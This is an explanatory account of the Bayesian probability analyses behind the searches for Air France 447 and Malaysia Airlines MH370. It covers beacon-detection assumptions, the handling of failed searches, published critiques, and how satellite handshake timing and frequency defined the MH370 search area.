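In May 2010 only one search ship was left, the Seabed Worker, with two REMUS vehicles. It was due to search an area northwest of the last position, an area of very uneven seabed that needed a second look, and the northern part of the rectangle. Soon after it started on the first area, the search was redirected because of sounds that the Emeraude had recorded ten months earlier.

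The submarine's receiver was not designed to pick up locator beacons, and nobody had tested it on one before the mission. From June 30, 2009, the crew used extra software and new settings, which increased its estimated range from 2,000 to about 3,200 meters. They also began to record the sounds it picked up. On May 6, 2010, the French defense ministry announced that analysts had re-examined these recordings and found two sources that resembled a beacon.

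The BEA sent the Seabed Worker to the spot, southwest of the last position, where it searched about 300 km² from May 7 to 12 and found nothing. Meanwhile, the navy's analysts found more apparent beacon signals in the same recordings but also disproved the first two, and it became clear that noise might have contaminated the data. By a final meeting on May 21, they had ruled out everything except one long series of sounds. The BEA, which never received the raw recordings, put little trust in that series because of its length, its loudness and the area over which it was spread. The wreck was later found 40 nautical miles from the area the ship had searched.

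Dolphin and whale clicks can be mistaken for a beacon in such recordings, because several species click near 37.5 kHz, sometimes in series that sound regular. A beacon's pulses last about ten milliseconds and come at precise intervals, so analysts can usually tell the two apart by measuring them closely.

The detour took six of the 22 days the ship spent on site that month. It probably did not delay the discovery, since none of the three areas on the original list contained the wreck.

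### Found near the center

Before the next search, the BEA considered that the beacons might never have worked and commissioned a probability map from Stone and colleagues. The new plan was to search outward from the center of the circle and skip only the areas that sonar had already covered, so areas where the tugs had heard no beacon were no longer ruled out.

The ship Alucia began work on March 25, 2011, with three REMUS vehicles operating in shifts day and night. On April 2, analysts saw a cluster of sonar echoes covering about 600 by 200 meters in the data from the 18th mission. The echoes came from a flat plain about 3,900 meters deep, surrounded by rough terrain. A vehicle went back with a camera, and by April 3 the searchers had photographs of an engine, a wing and landing gear. A second ship raised the flight data recorder on May 1 and the cockpit voice recorder on May 3.

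The BEA's figures for the whole operation are as follows.

| Operation | Dates | Area covered (km²) | Days on site | Cost (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface search and rescue | June 2009 | – | 26 | 80 (estimate) |
| Listening for the beacons | June–July 2009 | 22,000 | 30 | 9, with the next row |
| Towed sonar south of the last position | July–August 2009 | 1,230 | 22 | see above |
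| Sonar in and around the rectangle | April–May 2010 | 6,300 | 52 | 12 |
| Sonar from the center outward | March–April 2011 | 1,250 | 15 | 4 (estimate) |
| Recovery | April–June 2011 | – | 31 | 6 |

The three failed underwater searches cost 21 million euros, about five times as much as the one that succeeded. Part of the difference comes from the choice of ships. In 2010 the BEA hired vessels that could also raise wreckage, but the search found none. In 2011 it sent a search ship first and hired a recovery ship only after finding the wreck.

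### Why did nobody hear the beacons?

The wreck lay in a square of the search grid that the Fairmount Glacier had covered on June 22 and 23, 2009, three weeks after the crash. According to the aviation news service FlightGlobal, the head of the BEA, Jean-Paul Troadec, promised in May 2011 to find out why nobody had picked up the beacons there.

The BEA compared the tug's track with the position of the voice recorder. The hydrophone passed about 2,350 meters from the recorder's beacon at 12:30 on June 22, and about 2,000 meters from it at around 11:00 the next day, on the neighboring line. Both times it stayed within 2,500 meters of the beacon for half an hour. An operator could in theory have heard the beacon on either pass, since its range was two to three kilometers. The battery should not have been the problem, because its life was 31 days according to the manufacturer's records, and 42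 days for the other beacon.

These distances are estimates based on the ship's position and the hydrophone's average depth of about 2,200 meters, but they are consistent with each other. The recorder was 1,700 meters deeper than the hydrophone, so the two lines must have passed about 1,600 and 1,050 meters to the side of it. The sum is close to the normal spacing between lines, as expected if the recorder lay between them. The hydrophone was also higher than usual. The tugs generally kept theirs about 1,000 meters above the seabed, and at that height the two passes would have come within roughly 1,900 and 1,450 meters of the recorder. The crew may have kept the hydrophone high for safety, because they had only crude charts of the seabed and the ground around the plain was rough. The same hydrophone did hit the bottom at some point in the search.

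When the recovery team found the recorders, the flight data recorder's beacon was missing, and nobody ever found it. The voice recorder still had its beacon, but the impact had damaged the casing. Investigators tested this beacon with a new battery, and the two main accounts disagree about the result. Stone and colleagues wrote that it produced no signal, and took this as a sign that the crash had disabled both beacons. The BEA wrote that the signal was "not nominal", meaning outside its specification, and called the examination inconclusive. More than two years after the accident, it could not establish how well either beacon had worked just after the crash.

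Stone, Keller and colleagues (2019) had been more cautious in *Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447*, which they wrote before anyone had examined the beacon. They thought it likely that both beacons had failed or gone undetected for some other reason.

The BEA is right that the test cannot settle whether the beacons failed in the crash. The tested beacon could have survived the crash and then deteriorated during two years in salt water, and its condition is only indirect evidence about the other. The silence in June 2009 is also evidence of failure, because the operators would have had to miss a working beacon twice in 24 hours, with half an hour to listen each time. A moment's inattention could explain one miss, but two suggest a common cause, and dead beacons are the simplest candidate. A damaged beacon might also have been sending a signal too weak to carry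 two kilometers, or noise near the seabed might have masked the signal from a working one. The BEA could not test these possibilities properly, because nobody had measured the noise at the site and the US Navy keeps the sensitivity of its hydrophones secret. Failure in the crash remains the most likely explanation, but Stone and colleagues state it more firmly than the evidence allows.

A recording might have settled the question. One of the two towed hydrophones could not record, and the other did not record continuously. The operators listened live to the sound, shifted down to a pitch they could hear. The Emeraude recorded only from June 30, when it was already working in other areas. If the Fairmount Glacier's sound from June 22 and 23 had been recorded, analysts could have searched the two half-hours when the hydrophone was in range for a faint signal under the noise. They knew what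 rhythm to look for, since the manufacturer had measured this beacon at one pulse every 1.086 seconds.

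## How did the analysts reweight the failed searches for Air France 447?

In July 2010 the BEA asked Stone and colleagues' firm, Metron, to review all the evidence about the loss, including every failed search, and to draw a new map. Metron's analysts produced two maps, which the BEA published on January 20, 2011. For the main map, they treated the lack of signals from the locator beacons as evidence against the places where the tugs had listened. For the second, they assumed that both beacons had failed, so they gave the lack of signals no weight. Ten weeks later, searchers found the wreck in a high-probability area of the second map.

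The analysts, Stone and colleagues, described their work in a 2011 conference paper, written soon after the find, and in a 2014 journal article. The two accounts differ in some details, and the 2014 version is simpler.

### Mixing the prior map

The analysts mixed three distributions within the circle of 40 nautical miles. The first, weighted 0.35, was uniform over the circle. The second, also weighted 0.35, was based on the nine earlier loss-of-control accidents. It was a bell curve around the last known position with a standard deviation of 8 nautical miles in each direction, which puts 96% of the probability within 20 nautical miles. The third, weighted 0.30, came from tracing floating bodies back to the time of the crash.

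The nine accidents concentrated the probability near the center more than any other evidence did. Without the drift evidence, a square mile at the wreck's distance from the center was ten times as likely to contain the wreck as one near the edge of the circle. Two months before the wreck was found, Hyperveloce (2011) objected in *AF 447 Search to resume*, on a pilots' forum, that nine cases were few, that they had not all begun at the same altitude, and that the aircraft had fallen at very different rates. Hyperveloce also called the fixed weights subjective. These objections are fair, but the preference for the center did not depend on the exact weights. If the accidents had received one-tenth of the weight and the uniform distribution the rest, a square mile at the wreck's distance would still have been twice as likely to contain it as one near the edge.

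The analysts based the drift distribution on 33 bodies recovered between June 6 and 10. They left out pieces of the aircraft because they had no good model of how wind pushes such debris. Their formula for bodies came from experiments with a floating dummy. Under this formula, a wind of 5 meters per second moves a body downwind at 16 centimeters per second, or 14 km a day, and slightly to one side. They drew 16,000 starting positions for each group of bodies and traced each one backward in time in one-hour steps, adding random errors to the wind and the current. The resulting positions spread far beyond the circle, and the analysts cut the distribution off at the circle's edge. They gave it the lowest weight because they did not trust the estimates of the currents.

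By 2014 the analysts thought they should have multiplied by the drift evidence instead of mixing it with the other two distributions. A mixture treats drift as an alternative account of where the aircraft came down. But the bodies drifted from the crash site whatever had happened in the air, so the drift evidence applies to the other two distributions as well. Suppose two places are equally likely on the other evidence, with a density of 1 each, while the drift evidence gives them densities of 2 and 0.1. Multiplying makes the first place 20 times as likely as the second. The mixture, with its weight of 0.3 on drift, makes it only 1.8 times as likely. Mixing was still the safer mistake with currents this uncertain, because multiplying by a bad drift map could have reduced the probability at the true location almost to zero.

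### Four failed searches

The analysts represented the prior map by 75,000 particles and applied the update for a null result four times, once for each failed search.

The analysts began with the surface search, in which aircraft and ships found no debris for almost six days. For each particle, they simulated where debris from a crash there would have drifted each day, then compared its path with every leg of every search flight. They estimated the chance of spotting the debris from Coast Guard tables for a four-man raft, which is about the size of the galley that searchers eventually found. They then multiplied the chances of a miss on each leg to get q, the probability that the whole search would have missed debris from that particle.

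The analysts did not believe the result, because on these assumptions crews should probably have found something within six days. They supposed that the search had a 0.7 chance of having been ineffective for some unknown reason, and multiplied each particle's share by 0.7 + 0.3q. Even a particle whose debris the crews could hardly have missed kept 70% of its share. This is a sound way to treat a shared failure, because no number of extra flights can push the factor below 0.7. The choice of 0.7 is less sound, because the formula should use a probability assigned before anyone knew the outcome, and the analysts seem to have chosen the figure partly because the search had failed.

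For the beacon search, they estimated that a hydrophone passing within 1,730 meters to the side of a working beacon would detect it with a probability of at least 0.9. They used 0.9, because estimates based on manufacturers' specifications and operators' opinions had tended to be optimistic in earlier searches. They gave each beacon a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, both survived with a probability of 0.64 and exactly one with a probability of 0.32, so the chance of hearing at least one was

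0.64 × 0.99 + 0.32 × 0.9 = 0.92.

If the two beacons always survived or failed together, the probability of detecting at least one was 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The analysts did not know whether this or independent survival was closer to the truth, so they gave independence a weight of 0.25 and joint survival or failure a weight of 0.75. The weighted average was 0.77.

Accounts differ on where the 0.8 came from. The 2014 paper attributes it to survival data from previous crashes. But in a magazine article, *In Search of Air France Flight 447*, Stone (2011) wrote that the BEA's data had shown the beacons to be "highly reliable" and a double failure to be very unlikely, and that the analysts allowed for failure "in spite of this evidence". The magazine account is probably more accurate, because Stone wrote it soon after the find and it makes the figure look less scientific.

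The analysts gave each of the two sonar searches a detection probability of 0.9, which they considered cautious because the sonars had picked up objects as small as oil drums.

The two papers differ as follows.

| Failed search | Conference paper (2011) | Journal article (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Surface search | Update as if the search had been fully effective, then a blend of 30% of the result with 70% of a map that omits drift | Each particle's share multiplied by 0.7 + 0.3q |
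| Beacon search | 0.77 for the first 30 days after the crash, then 0.385 | 0.77 throughout |
| Sonar, 2009 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sonar, 2010 | 0.9 on most ground, 0.5 where the images were less reliable, 0.1 on some ridges | 0.9 throughout |

The two versions differ most in how they treat the surface search. In the conference version, the drift evidence passes through two blends, each with a weight of 0.3. If the surface search left the proportions unchanged, the drift evidence ended up with only 9% of the weight, compared with 30% in the 2014 version. According to the 2014 paper, the BEA used the paper's map to plan the successful search. But the passages Hyperveloce quoted from the January 2011 report match the conference version, so the BEA probably received that version's map. The change between versions probably made little difference near the center, where the evidence from the nine accidents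 dominated.

The conference paper also gives the cumulative detection probability on the main map, starting from the underwater searches. It was 0.41 after the beacon search, 0.45 after the 2009 sonar search and 0.58 after the 2010 one. Together, the three searches had a 42% chance of missing the wreck even though it was in the circle, so their failure was not a strong reason to doubt the circle.

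### How likely were dead beacons?

The analysts drew the second map because they still had doubts about the beacons, even though the main map already allowed for beacon failure. They left out the beacon search and kept everything else. Without the beacon search, the cumulative detection probability falls from 0.58 to 0.29.

Stone and colleagues never published a probability that both beacons had failed, but one follows from their assumptions. If the beacons were independent, both failed with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If they shared the same fate, the probability was 0.2. With the weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the result is

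0.25 × 0.04 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.16.

The null results then raise this figure. If both beacons were dead, the three underwater searches had a 0.71 chance of finding nothing. Averaged over dead and working beacons, the chance was 0.42. Bayes' rule gives

0.16 × 0.71 / 0.42 = 0.27.

The analysts' own numbers implied that at least one beacon working was nearly three times as likely as both failing. The BEA received two maps without this figure, which it needed to decide how much to rely on each.

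The probability was already 0.27 after the beacon search alone (0.16 / 0.59), and more than 7,000 km² of sonar searching did not change it. An empty sonar sweep of ground where the tugs had listened makes dead beacons less likely, because a wreck there would have stayed hidden only if its beacons were dead. Sweeping other ground and finding nothing makes dead beacons more likely, and here the two effects canceled out.

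The starting figure matters much more. If the analysts had used the BEA's reliability data to put the chance of a double failure at 0.02, for example, the same null results would have raised it only to about 0.04. A planner would have had little reason to look at the second map. Stone and colleagues call that map "remarkably accurate" in retrospect, but its accuracy depended on assuming a double failure, which was unlikely by their own figures.

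### Counting one silence twice

The Fairmount Glacier passed the wreck twice, at lateral distances of roughly 1,600 and 1,050 meters, both within the analysts' limit of 1,730 meters. According to the 2014 paper, the analysts multiplied a particle's probability of escaping detection by 0.23 for each pass within that distance of it. A particle at the wreck's location therefore kept 0.23 × 0.23 ≈ 0.05 of its share.

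That is too severe, because the 0.23 includes the 0.16 probability that both beacons were dead, and the factor cannot fall below 0.16 however many passes the tugs made. Adding the small chance that the tugs missed a working beacon twice brings the factor to 0.17. The analysts' method therefore left the probability that the wreck was there at about a third of what it should have been. Since the tugs' lines were about 2,600 meters apart, the same double counting would have affected about a third of the ground they covered. It would also have made the 0.58, and therefore the 0.27, slightly too high.

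The double counting changes the order in which a planner would search. The next table compares a square mile at the wreck's location with a square mile near the circle's edge that nobody had searched underwater. It leaves out the drift evidence and the surface search.

| Treatment of the two silent passes | Share kept at the wreck's location | Probability relative to the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored, as on the second map | 1 | 10 |
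| Beacon failure shared by both passes | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| Passes independent, as on the main map | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Treating the passes as independent makes the wreck's location less likely than ground at the far edge of the circle, but that location remains the better place to look if the passes could have failed for the same reason.

The analysts had avoided this mistake with the surface search by allowing for a single cause that could have spoiled every flight. They could have done the same for the beacons by computing a joint distribution over beacon failure and location. Each particle would have had one probability for dead beacons and another for working ones, and adding the two at each location would have produced a single map.

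A joint distribution would not have singled out the wreck site, though. Even with the correct factor of 0.17, ground the tugs had not covered would have been six times as likely as covered ground at the same distance from the last known position. On the main map, most of the high-probability area lay on the opposite side of that position from the wreck. In the forum thread *AF 447 Search to resume*, auraflyer (2011) described this area as a rough semicircle almost entirely to the south. On the second map, the area was roughly a full circle with a radius of six or seven nautical miles, which also included ground to the north. The wreck lay to the north-northeast, close to the circle's edge.

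### Welsh's criticisms and Stone's reply

Welsh (2014), a statistician at the Australian National University, commented on the 2014 paper in the same journal. In *Discussion*, he admired the analysis and agreed that a Bayesian approach suited the problem, but he doubted some of the reasons given for it. The analysts had argued that a crash happens only once, so its probabilities must be subjective. Welsh pointed out that they had used data from nine similar crashes, which makes it hard to call this one unique. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, replied that those data did not remove the need for subjective judgment, since they could not determine, for example, how much weight to give the accidents relative to the drift evidence.

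Welsh's next question is harder to answer. He asked whether the analysts had included uncertainty about the scenario weights and about a parameter called α, since a Bayesian analysis carries through to the result only the uncertainty that analysts include. α determines how long the random errors in the simulated currents last. The analysts gave these errors a standard deviation of 0.22 knots and set α so that the correlation between them halves every hour. Errors that short mostly cancel out, so over five days they move a particle by only about 4 nautical miles in each direction. If the correlation took a day to halve, they would move it about 17.

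The longer time seems more realistic, because the drift committee had estimated that its errors after five days were 25 to 100 km (13 to 54 nautical miles). Uneven currents also spread the particles apart, so the total uncertainty was larger than the random errors alone. Still, the choice of α could have made the drift map look more precise than it was. Stone did not answer the question about α directly, but he said the "uncertainties in the uncertainties" would have made him hesitate to rely on the drift map alone. The map's low weight limited the damage from a bad choice of α.

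Welsh also questioned whether the method explained the difference between the 2010 and 2011 searches, since different information and beliefs might explain it just as well. He asked whether a Bayesian analysis of the drift committee's information would have produced a different search area. Stone thought it would have, based on his team's drift map, which spread over a very large area and gave the committee's rectangle very little probability. He thought the map would have been "a pretty good prior distribution" by itself. This supports his view that the committee had been too confident. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because his team used 33 bodies recovered over five days and the committee used six sightings of bodies and debris from three days.

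The beacons were Welsh's best example. If the analysts had believed that the tugs' search ruled out the area it covered, and had built that into the prior map, the next search would not have found the wreck. He concluded that the method's users deserved more credit than the method itself. Stone responded by pointing to the Coast Guard's search-planning software, which officers with no special expertise in Bayesian analysis use every day. The example shows that trained users can handle routine cases, but it is less relevant to Air France 447. Welsh has the better argument there, because the analysts had to decide for themselves how far to distrust the beacons.

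Stone conceded that a joint distribution would have been better than giving the BEA two maps, one that assumed the beacons had worked and one that assumed they had failed, repeating an admission from the 2014 paper. The main map did allow for some chance of failure. A joint distribution would also have given an estimate of the probability that the beacons had failed. Stone added that working beacons would very probably have led to an early find, in which case his team would never have joined the search.

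His team's figures support that last remark. Given the wreck's location and the two silent passes, the probability that both beacons had failed rises to 0.16 / 0.17, or about 0.96. This assumes nothing else could have spoiled both passes. If the two passes amounted to only one chance of hearing a beacon, for instance because the hydrophone was too far above the seabed both times, the probability is 0.70.

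### Did the maps find the wreck?

In *Finding the Lost Flight*, Metron says that its map "guided searchers to the location of the wreckage". The company quotes Troadec, the BEA's director, who wrote that the study had indicated a strong possibility of finding the wreck near the center of the circle, where searchers did find it.

The quotation comes from *Undersea search operations to find the wreckage of the A 330* (2011), a note by Troadec that the forum user TW 843 reposted in full. The rest of the note gives Metron a smaller role. The BEA planned to search all 10,000 km² of the circle that sonar had not covered, and Metron's study assigned probabilities to the regions within it. In its later review, the BEA similarly wrote that Metron's findings "reinforced" its own analysis.

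The planned search would therefore have found the wreck without a probability map, provided the money and the weather lasted. The maps could only affect the order of the search. In 2011 the vehicles covered about 1,250 km² in 24 search missions and found the wreck on the 18th, about nine days after work began. That suggests a pace of roughly 100 km² a day, at which the full 10,000 km² would have taken over three months and a search in random order would have taken about seven weeks on average to find the wreck. Starting in the center saved perhaps six weeks of ship time.

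Metron does not deserve all the credit even for that saving. According to Ollitrault and colleagues, the drift committee's leader had already suggested much the same area. The BEA and its Russian counterpart had supplied the evidence from the nine accidents, and the BEA had its own doubts about the beacons.

It is unclear which map the planners followed. According to the 2014 paper, the BEA used the main map, but the BEA's review reproduces only the second. A search that starts at the last known position and works outward fits both, because that position is at the edge of the favored area on one map and near the middle of it on the other. The maps probably gave the BEA more confidence in a plan it was already moving toward.

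### Would a Bayesian plan have saved a year?

Stone and colleagues claim that planning the 2010 search without a Bayesian approach delayed the discovery by up to one year. That search began on April 2, and the 2011 search found the wreck exactly a year later. The delay was therefore a full year only if a better plan would have sent the ships to the right place almost immediately.

The timing was feasible. BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A330-203 registered F-GZCP and operated by Air France* dates an international group's preparation for the 2010 search to between September 2009 and January 2010, and the Russian briefing on the nine accidents fell early in that period. Metron was also available. It had analyzed the beacon search in 2009, and the BEA saw this Bayesian analysis while planning that August's sonar search. The sonar search missed the wreck, but the ship had time to cover only three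 or four squares of the grid.

Whether a map drawn in early 2010 would have worked depends on what it assumed about the beacons. If the planners had used the prior map without the drift evidence, assumed shared beacon failure, and searched the most probable ground first, they would probably have found the wreck in April 2010, about eleven months before the actual discovery. Only ground within about 19 nautical miles of the last known position could have ranked above the wreck's location. That area is at most 4,000 km², and the ships covered more than that in April.

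If the planners had treated the passes as independent, as the 2014 paper did, every area within the circle where nobody had listened or used sonar would have ranked above the wreck's location. The ships might have spent the whole season searching those areas. Stone and colleagues' claim is therefore plausible for the joint analysis they later wished they had done, but much less plausible for a map made by the method they describe.

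Searching outward from the last known position would have been simpler and faster than either plan. A disk centered there and just reaching the wreck covers about 460 km², which would have taken less than three days to search at the pace of April 2010. But the BEA would have had to disregard a month of listening for the beacons, which its own data at the time showed to be highly reliable.

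## How was the MH370 search area calculated?

The Air France searchers knew where their aircraft had been about five minutes before it crashed, but Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 flew on for about six hours after its last radar echo without sending a position. Analysts had to estimate its location from the timing and frequency of a few satellite signals, sent by equipment not designed for navigation. The timing put the aircraft on a curve across the Indian Ocean that was accurate to about 10 km but more than 2,000 km long. Estimates of where along the curve the aircraft was, and how far to either side it fell, depended much more on assumptions about the flight.

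In *Bayesian Methods in the Search for MH370* (2016), Davey, Gordon and three colleagues at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group describe how they turned these signals into a probability map. They used the particle filter, which Neil Gordon is best known for introducing.

### Seven handshakes

The Boeing 777 left Kuala Lumpur for Beijing at 16:42 UTC on March 7, 2014 (00:42 on March 8 in Malaysia), with 239 people on board. It sent its last automatic position report at 17:07 and disappeared from air traffic controllers' screens at 17:21. Malaysian military radar tracked it turning back across the country and then flying northwest up the Strait of Malacca, and last detected it at 18:22.

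The aircraft's satellite terminal had also stopped responding for a while. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *MH370* (2015), it did not answer an automatic query at 18:03 but was working again at 18:25, when it logged back on to the network of the British satellite company Inmarsat. If the network's ground station in Perth, Western Australia, receives nothing from an aircraft for an hour, it sends a query, and the terminal replies automatically. Investigators call each such exchange, and each log-on, a handshake.

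The ground station logs when a handshake reply arrives and at what frequency, but the handshake does not include the aircraft's position. ATSB's *MH370* (2014) says the station began logging the timing only after the loss of Air France 447, when the satellite operator suggested it could help locate aircraft.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Usable timing | Usable frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:25 | First handshake: the aircraft logs on | Yes | No |
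| 18:28 | Further messages after the log-on | Yes | Yes |
| 18:39 | Unanswered phone call from the ground | No | Yes |
| 19:41, 20:41, 21:41, 22:41 | Second to fifth handshakes | Yes | Yes |
| 23:14 | Unanswered phone call from the ground | No | Yes |
| 00:11 | Sixth handshake | Yes | Yes |
| 00:19 | Seventh handshake: the aircraft logs on again | Yes | No |
| 01:16 | The aircraft does not reply | – | – |

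Davey and colleagues discarded the frequencies from the two log-ons because the terminal had just restarted and had not settled down.

### From a delay to an arc

A signal from the ground station to the aircraft and back passes through the satellite in both directions. If c is the speed of light, the round trip takes

T = (2 / c) × (distance from ground station to satellite + distance from satellite to aircraft).

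The analysts knew where the ground station and the satellite were, so the delay gave them the distance from the satellite to the aircraft. Each extra thousandth of a second meant the aircraft was 150 km farther away. They subtracted a fixed delay in the electronics, which they estimated using data from the aircraft's time on the ground, the start of the flight and the flight before it. On the aircraft's previous 20 flights, the remaining errors in ordinary messages had a standard deviation of 29 microseconds, or about 4 km of distance. The ATSB allowed a tolerance of 10 km on the Earth's surface.

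The points on the Earth's surface at a given distance from the satellite form a ring. ATSB's *Considerations on defining the search area* explains that the aircraft could not have flown fast enough to reach some parts of each ring, so only an arc remains. The seventh arc comes from the seventh handshake, at 00:19, when the aircraft had probably just run out of fuel. ATSB's *The Seventh Arc* gives its full extent as 20 to 40 degrees south.

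At 00:19 the aircraft sent two messages eight seconds apart, and the timing of the second had an error that sometimes occurs when a terminal logs on. Such errors are always close to a multiple of 7,820 microseconds. Davey and colleagues could remove the error without fully understanding its cause, because being off by one multiple would move the ring by more than 1,000 km. The corrected timing still differed slightly from that of the first message, so the analysts used both and assumed larger errors than usual.

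### North or south?

The Doppler effect raises the received frequency of a signal when sender and receiver approach each other and lowers it when they move apart. MH370's terminal adjusted its frequency before transmitting to cancel the shift from its own motion. But its calculation treated the satellite as stationary over the equator, when in fact the satellite moved up to 1.6 degrees north and south each day. The small shift that remained depended on the aircraft's speed and direction, so the analysts could compare it with the shift they would expect from any proposed path.

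The errors in flight had a standard deviation of about 4.3 hertz, on a signal of 1.6 billion hertz. The baseline also drifted during flights in ways nobody could fully explain. Davey and colleagues therefore assumed a larger standard deviation of 7 hertz and treated the baseline as unknown. With these allowances, a single reading gave the aircraft's speed to within about 50 knots and its direction to within about 40 degrees.

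The rings alone fit two groups of paths, one leading north toward Asia and the other south into the Indian Ocean. The frequency was enough to choose between them. At 18:28 it matched the northwesterly course that radar had shown. By the phone call at 18:39 it matched only southerly courses, and the frequencies predicted for northerly courses were off by more than ten standard deviations. The aircraft must therefore have turned south in those 11 minutes. The analysts had at first left out the call, and without it the turn could have come at any time in a period of more than an hour.

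This conclusion about the turn assumes that the aircraft was flying level at 18:39, because the terminal did not correct for climbing or descending. But the whole series of readings also supports a southern route. The ATSB's working group simulated 1,000 paths in all directions, and only those into the southern Indian Ocean had expected frequencies that fit the readings.

### How does an airliner fly when nobody is watching?

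The prior map started from the radar track. Davey and colleagues used the aircraft's position and direction at 18:02, with standard deviations of half a nautical mile and 1 degree. The aircraft was so far from the radar at the last echo, at 18:22, that the measured position was probably inaccurate, so they used that echo only as a sign that the aircraft had not yet turned.

From there they needed a model of how an airliner moves during the hour between two handshakes. In cruise, the autopilot holds a speed and a direction with small fluctuations. An ordinary random walk describes this badly, because over six hours it drifts to speeds that no airliner can fly. The analysts used an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull back toward a set value. If x is the speed and s the speed set on the autopilot, then in a short time dt

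change in x = −β × (x − s) × dt + random noise.

The number β determines how strongly the autopilot corrects a deviation. The analysts estimated β and the noise from recorded data from other flights by the same type of aircraft. They did the same for the direction and for errors in the wind forecast. They also modeled five ways of steering with the autopilot, because these lead to different places. For example, an aircraft that holds a constant compass heading gradually curves, because the direction of magnetic north varies from place to place.

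The model then adds deliberate turns, speed changes and altitude changes at random times. A turn can be up to 180 degrees in either direction, and a new speed can be anywhere from Mach 0.73 to 0.84 (73% to 84% of the speed of sound). Because the analysts did not want to assume how often the pilot had maneuvered, each simulated flight draws its own average time between maneuvers, from six minutes to ten hours, with an even chance that it is less than one hour.

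### Weighing the simulated flights

Each particle is a complete simulated flight with a weight. The computer draws a starting point, simulates the flight as far as the next satellite message and calculates the timing and frequency that the ground station should have recorded. It then multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of the actual readings given that path:

new weight = old weight × p(readings | simulated path).

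For an ordinary timing error, a path that misses the ring by 29 microseconds, or 4 km, keeps 61% of the weight of a path that matches exactly, and one that misses by three times as much keeps 1%. The computer splits each promising path into several copies, which then make different random maneuvers. It drops most of the paths whose weight has become negligible. The final weights of the surviving paths give the probability distribution along the seventh arc.

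Most of the remaining probability is on flights that turned south and then kept nearly straight. The probability that the average time between maneuvers exceeded one hour rose from an initial 50% to 97%. The model allowed turns, but a path with several random turns seldom meets every ring at the right time. Suppose, with invented figures, that straight flights and flights with two extra turns are equally likely at first. If 1 in 100 of the straight flights matches the rings and 1 in 10,000 of the others does, straight flights become 100 times as likely as the others.

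This is how the analysts could favor one part of the arc even though the final timing fits every point on it equally well. The reasoning is sound if the aircraft was on autopilot and nobody intervened much. If somebody made several turns late in the flight, the area marked most probable could be the wrong one, and the satellite data might not reveal the error.

Faster flights reach the arc farther south, so restricting the speed to above Mach 0.8 would shift the map south. Davey and colleagues justified their speed range by the fuel supply, which would have run out too soon at much higher speeds. Lower speeds do not fit the rings. They also tried many other changes, such as leaving out each measurement in turn, and found that only the speed range and the model of the descent made a significant difference.

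The frequency eliminated the northern paths but, surprisingly, hardly changed the shape of the distribution along the southern part of the arc. In the working group's 2014 analyses, by contrast, an error of 1 hertz in the baseline moved the estimated position by about 100 km.

### Sixty tests on six flights

The analysts tested the method on six flights whose true paths they knew. Four were earlier flights by the same aircraft, and two were by other aircraft in the air at the same time as MH370. For each flight they picked messages about an hour apart, to imitate the data from MH370, and ran the filter to see where it placed the aircraft at the end. They did this with ten selections of messages per flight, which made sixty tests.

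Davey and colleagues scored each test by adding up the probability of every place that was at least as probable on the map as the true location. A score of 0.3 means that a search in order of probability, starting with the most probable places, would reach the aircraft after covering 30% of the map's total probability. If the maps are well calibrated, the scores should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest score was about 0.85, so the true location always lay within the region holding about 85% of the probability. They expected only about 50 of the 60 tests to score 0.85 or lower, and concluded that their maps were slightly too cautious.

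The evidence for that caution is weaker than it looks. The ten tests on each flight share the same route, the same winds and sometimes the same messages, so their scores are correlated, as the analysts acknowledged. If the maps were well calibrated, the highest score would average 0.98 in sixty independent tests and 0.86 in six, and the analysts' highest score was almost exactly 0.86. The tests make it unlikely that the method is badly overconfident, but they can't show that the maps err on the side of caution.

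These were also ordinary airline flights. In some of them, the aircraft briefly changed direction and then returned to its old course, a maneuver that the filter handles poorly. This shifts the path sideways but is hard to detect in hourly data, and it moved the peak of the map away from the true location. The analysts reasoned that their model suited an abnormal flight like MH370 because it allowed for more maneuvering than normal flights contain.

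They also ran a test closer to the actual case, starting the filter at 17:01, before MH370 turned back, and ignoring the radar. The aircraft's turns over the next hour were sharper than any in the six test flights, but the filter still produced a map of the same broad region, though somewhat wider and reaching farther north. The southern location therefore doesn't depend on assuming that the radar track was MH370's.

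All the tests ended while the aircraft was still cruising, so they could not check any assumption about how far MH370 traveled after its last message.

### How far from the arc?

The terminal's log-on at 00:19 is the best clue to how the flight ended. Terminals rarely log on in mid-flight, and the most likely reason is that the power has failed and come back. The ATSB proposed that one engine ran out of fuel and the other followed within minutes, so the terminal lost power and the autopilot switched off. A small backup generator would then have started automatically, which takes about a minute, and the terminal would have needed another 2 minutes and 40 seconds to restart. The aircraft would have been without engines for nearly four minutes when the terminal logged on. This timing is consistent with the fuel the aircraft had left. The passenger entertainment system should also have connected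 about 90 seconds after the log-on, as it had at 18:25, but it never did, which suggests that the power soon failed again.

How far the aircraft then travelled depends on whether anyone was flying it. Without a pilot, it would probably have entered a spiral. The ATSB used the loss-of-control accidents that the BEA had studied for Air France 447, in which every aircraft came down within 20 nautical miles. A pilot could have glided the aircraft more than 100 nautical miles.

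The ATSB was planning a search of about 60,000 km², so a wider strip would have to be shorter.

| Assumption about the descent | Width of strip (nautical miles) | Length of arc it could cover (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest glide from 35,000 feet, in any direction | 250 | 130 |
| Longest glide from 29,000 feet, in any direction | 190 | 191 |
| Realistic glide from 29,000 feet, without turning back | 85 | 381 |
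| No pilot, with a margin for error | 50 | 648 |
| No pilot, with no margin | 30 | 1,080 |

The ATSB placed 30 of the strip's 50 nautical miles on the far side of the arc and 20 on the near side because the aircraft was heading southeast across it. It assumed that nobody was flying the aircraft, partly because nobody on board had made radio contact for seven hours and the aircraft had probably made no large turn for five. This pattern resembles earlier accidents in which the crew had lost consciousness. The ATSB also made this assumption because allowing for a long glide would have made the search area impractically large. It stressed that the assumption served only to define a search area and was not a finding about the cause.

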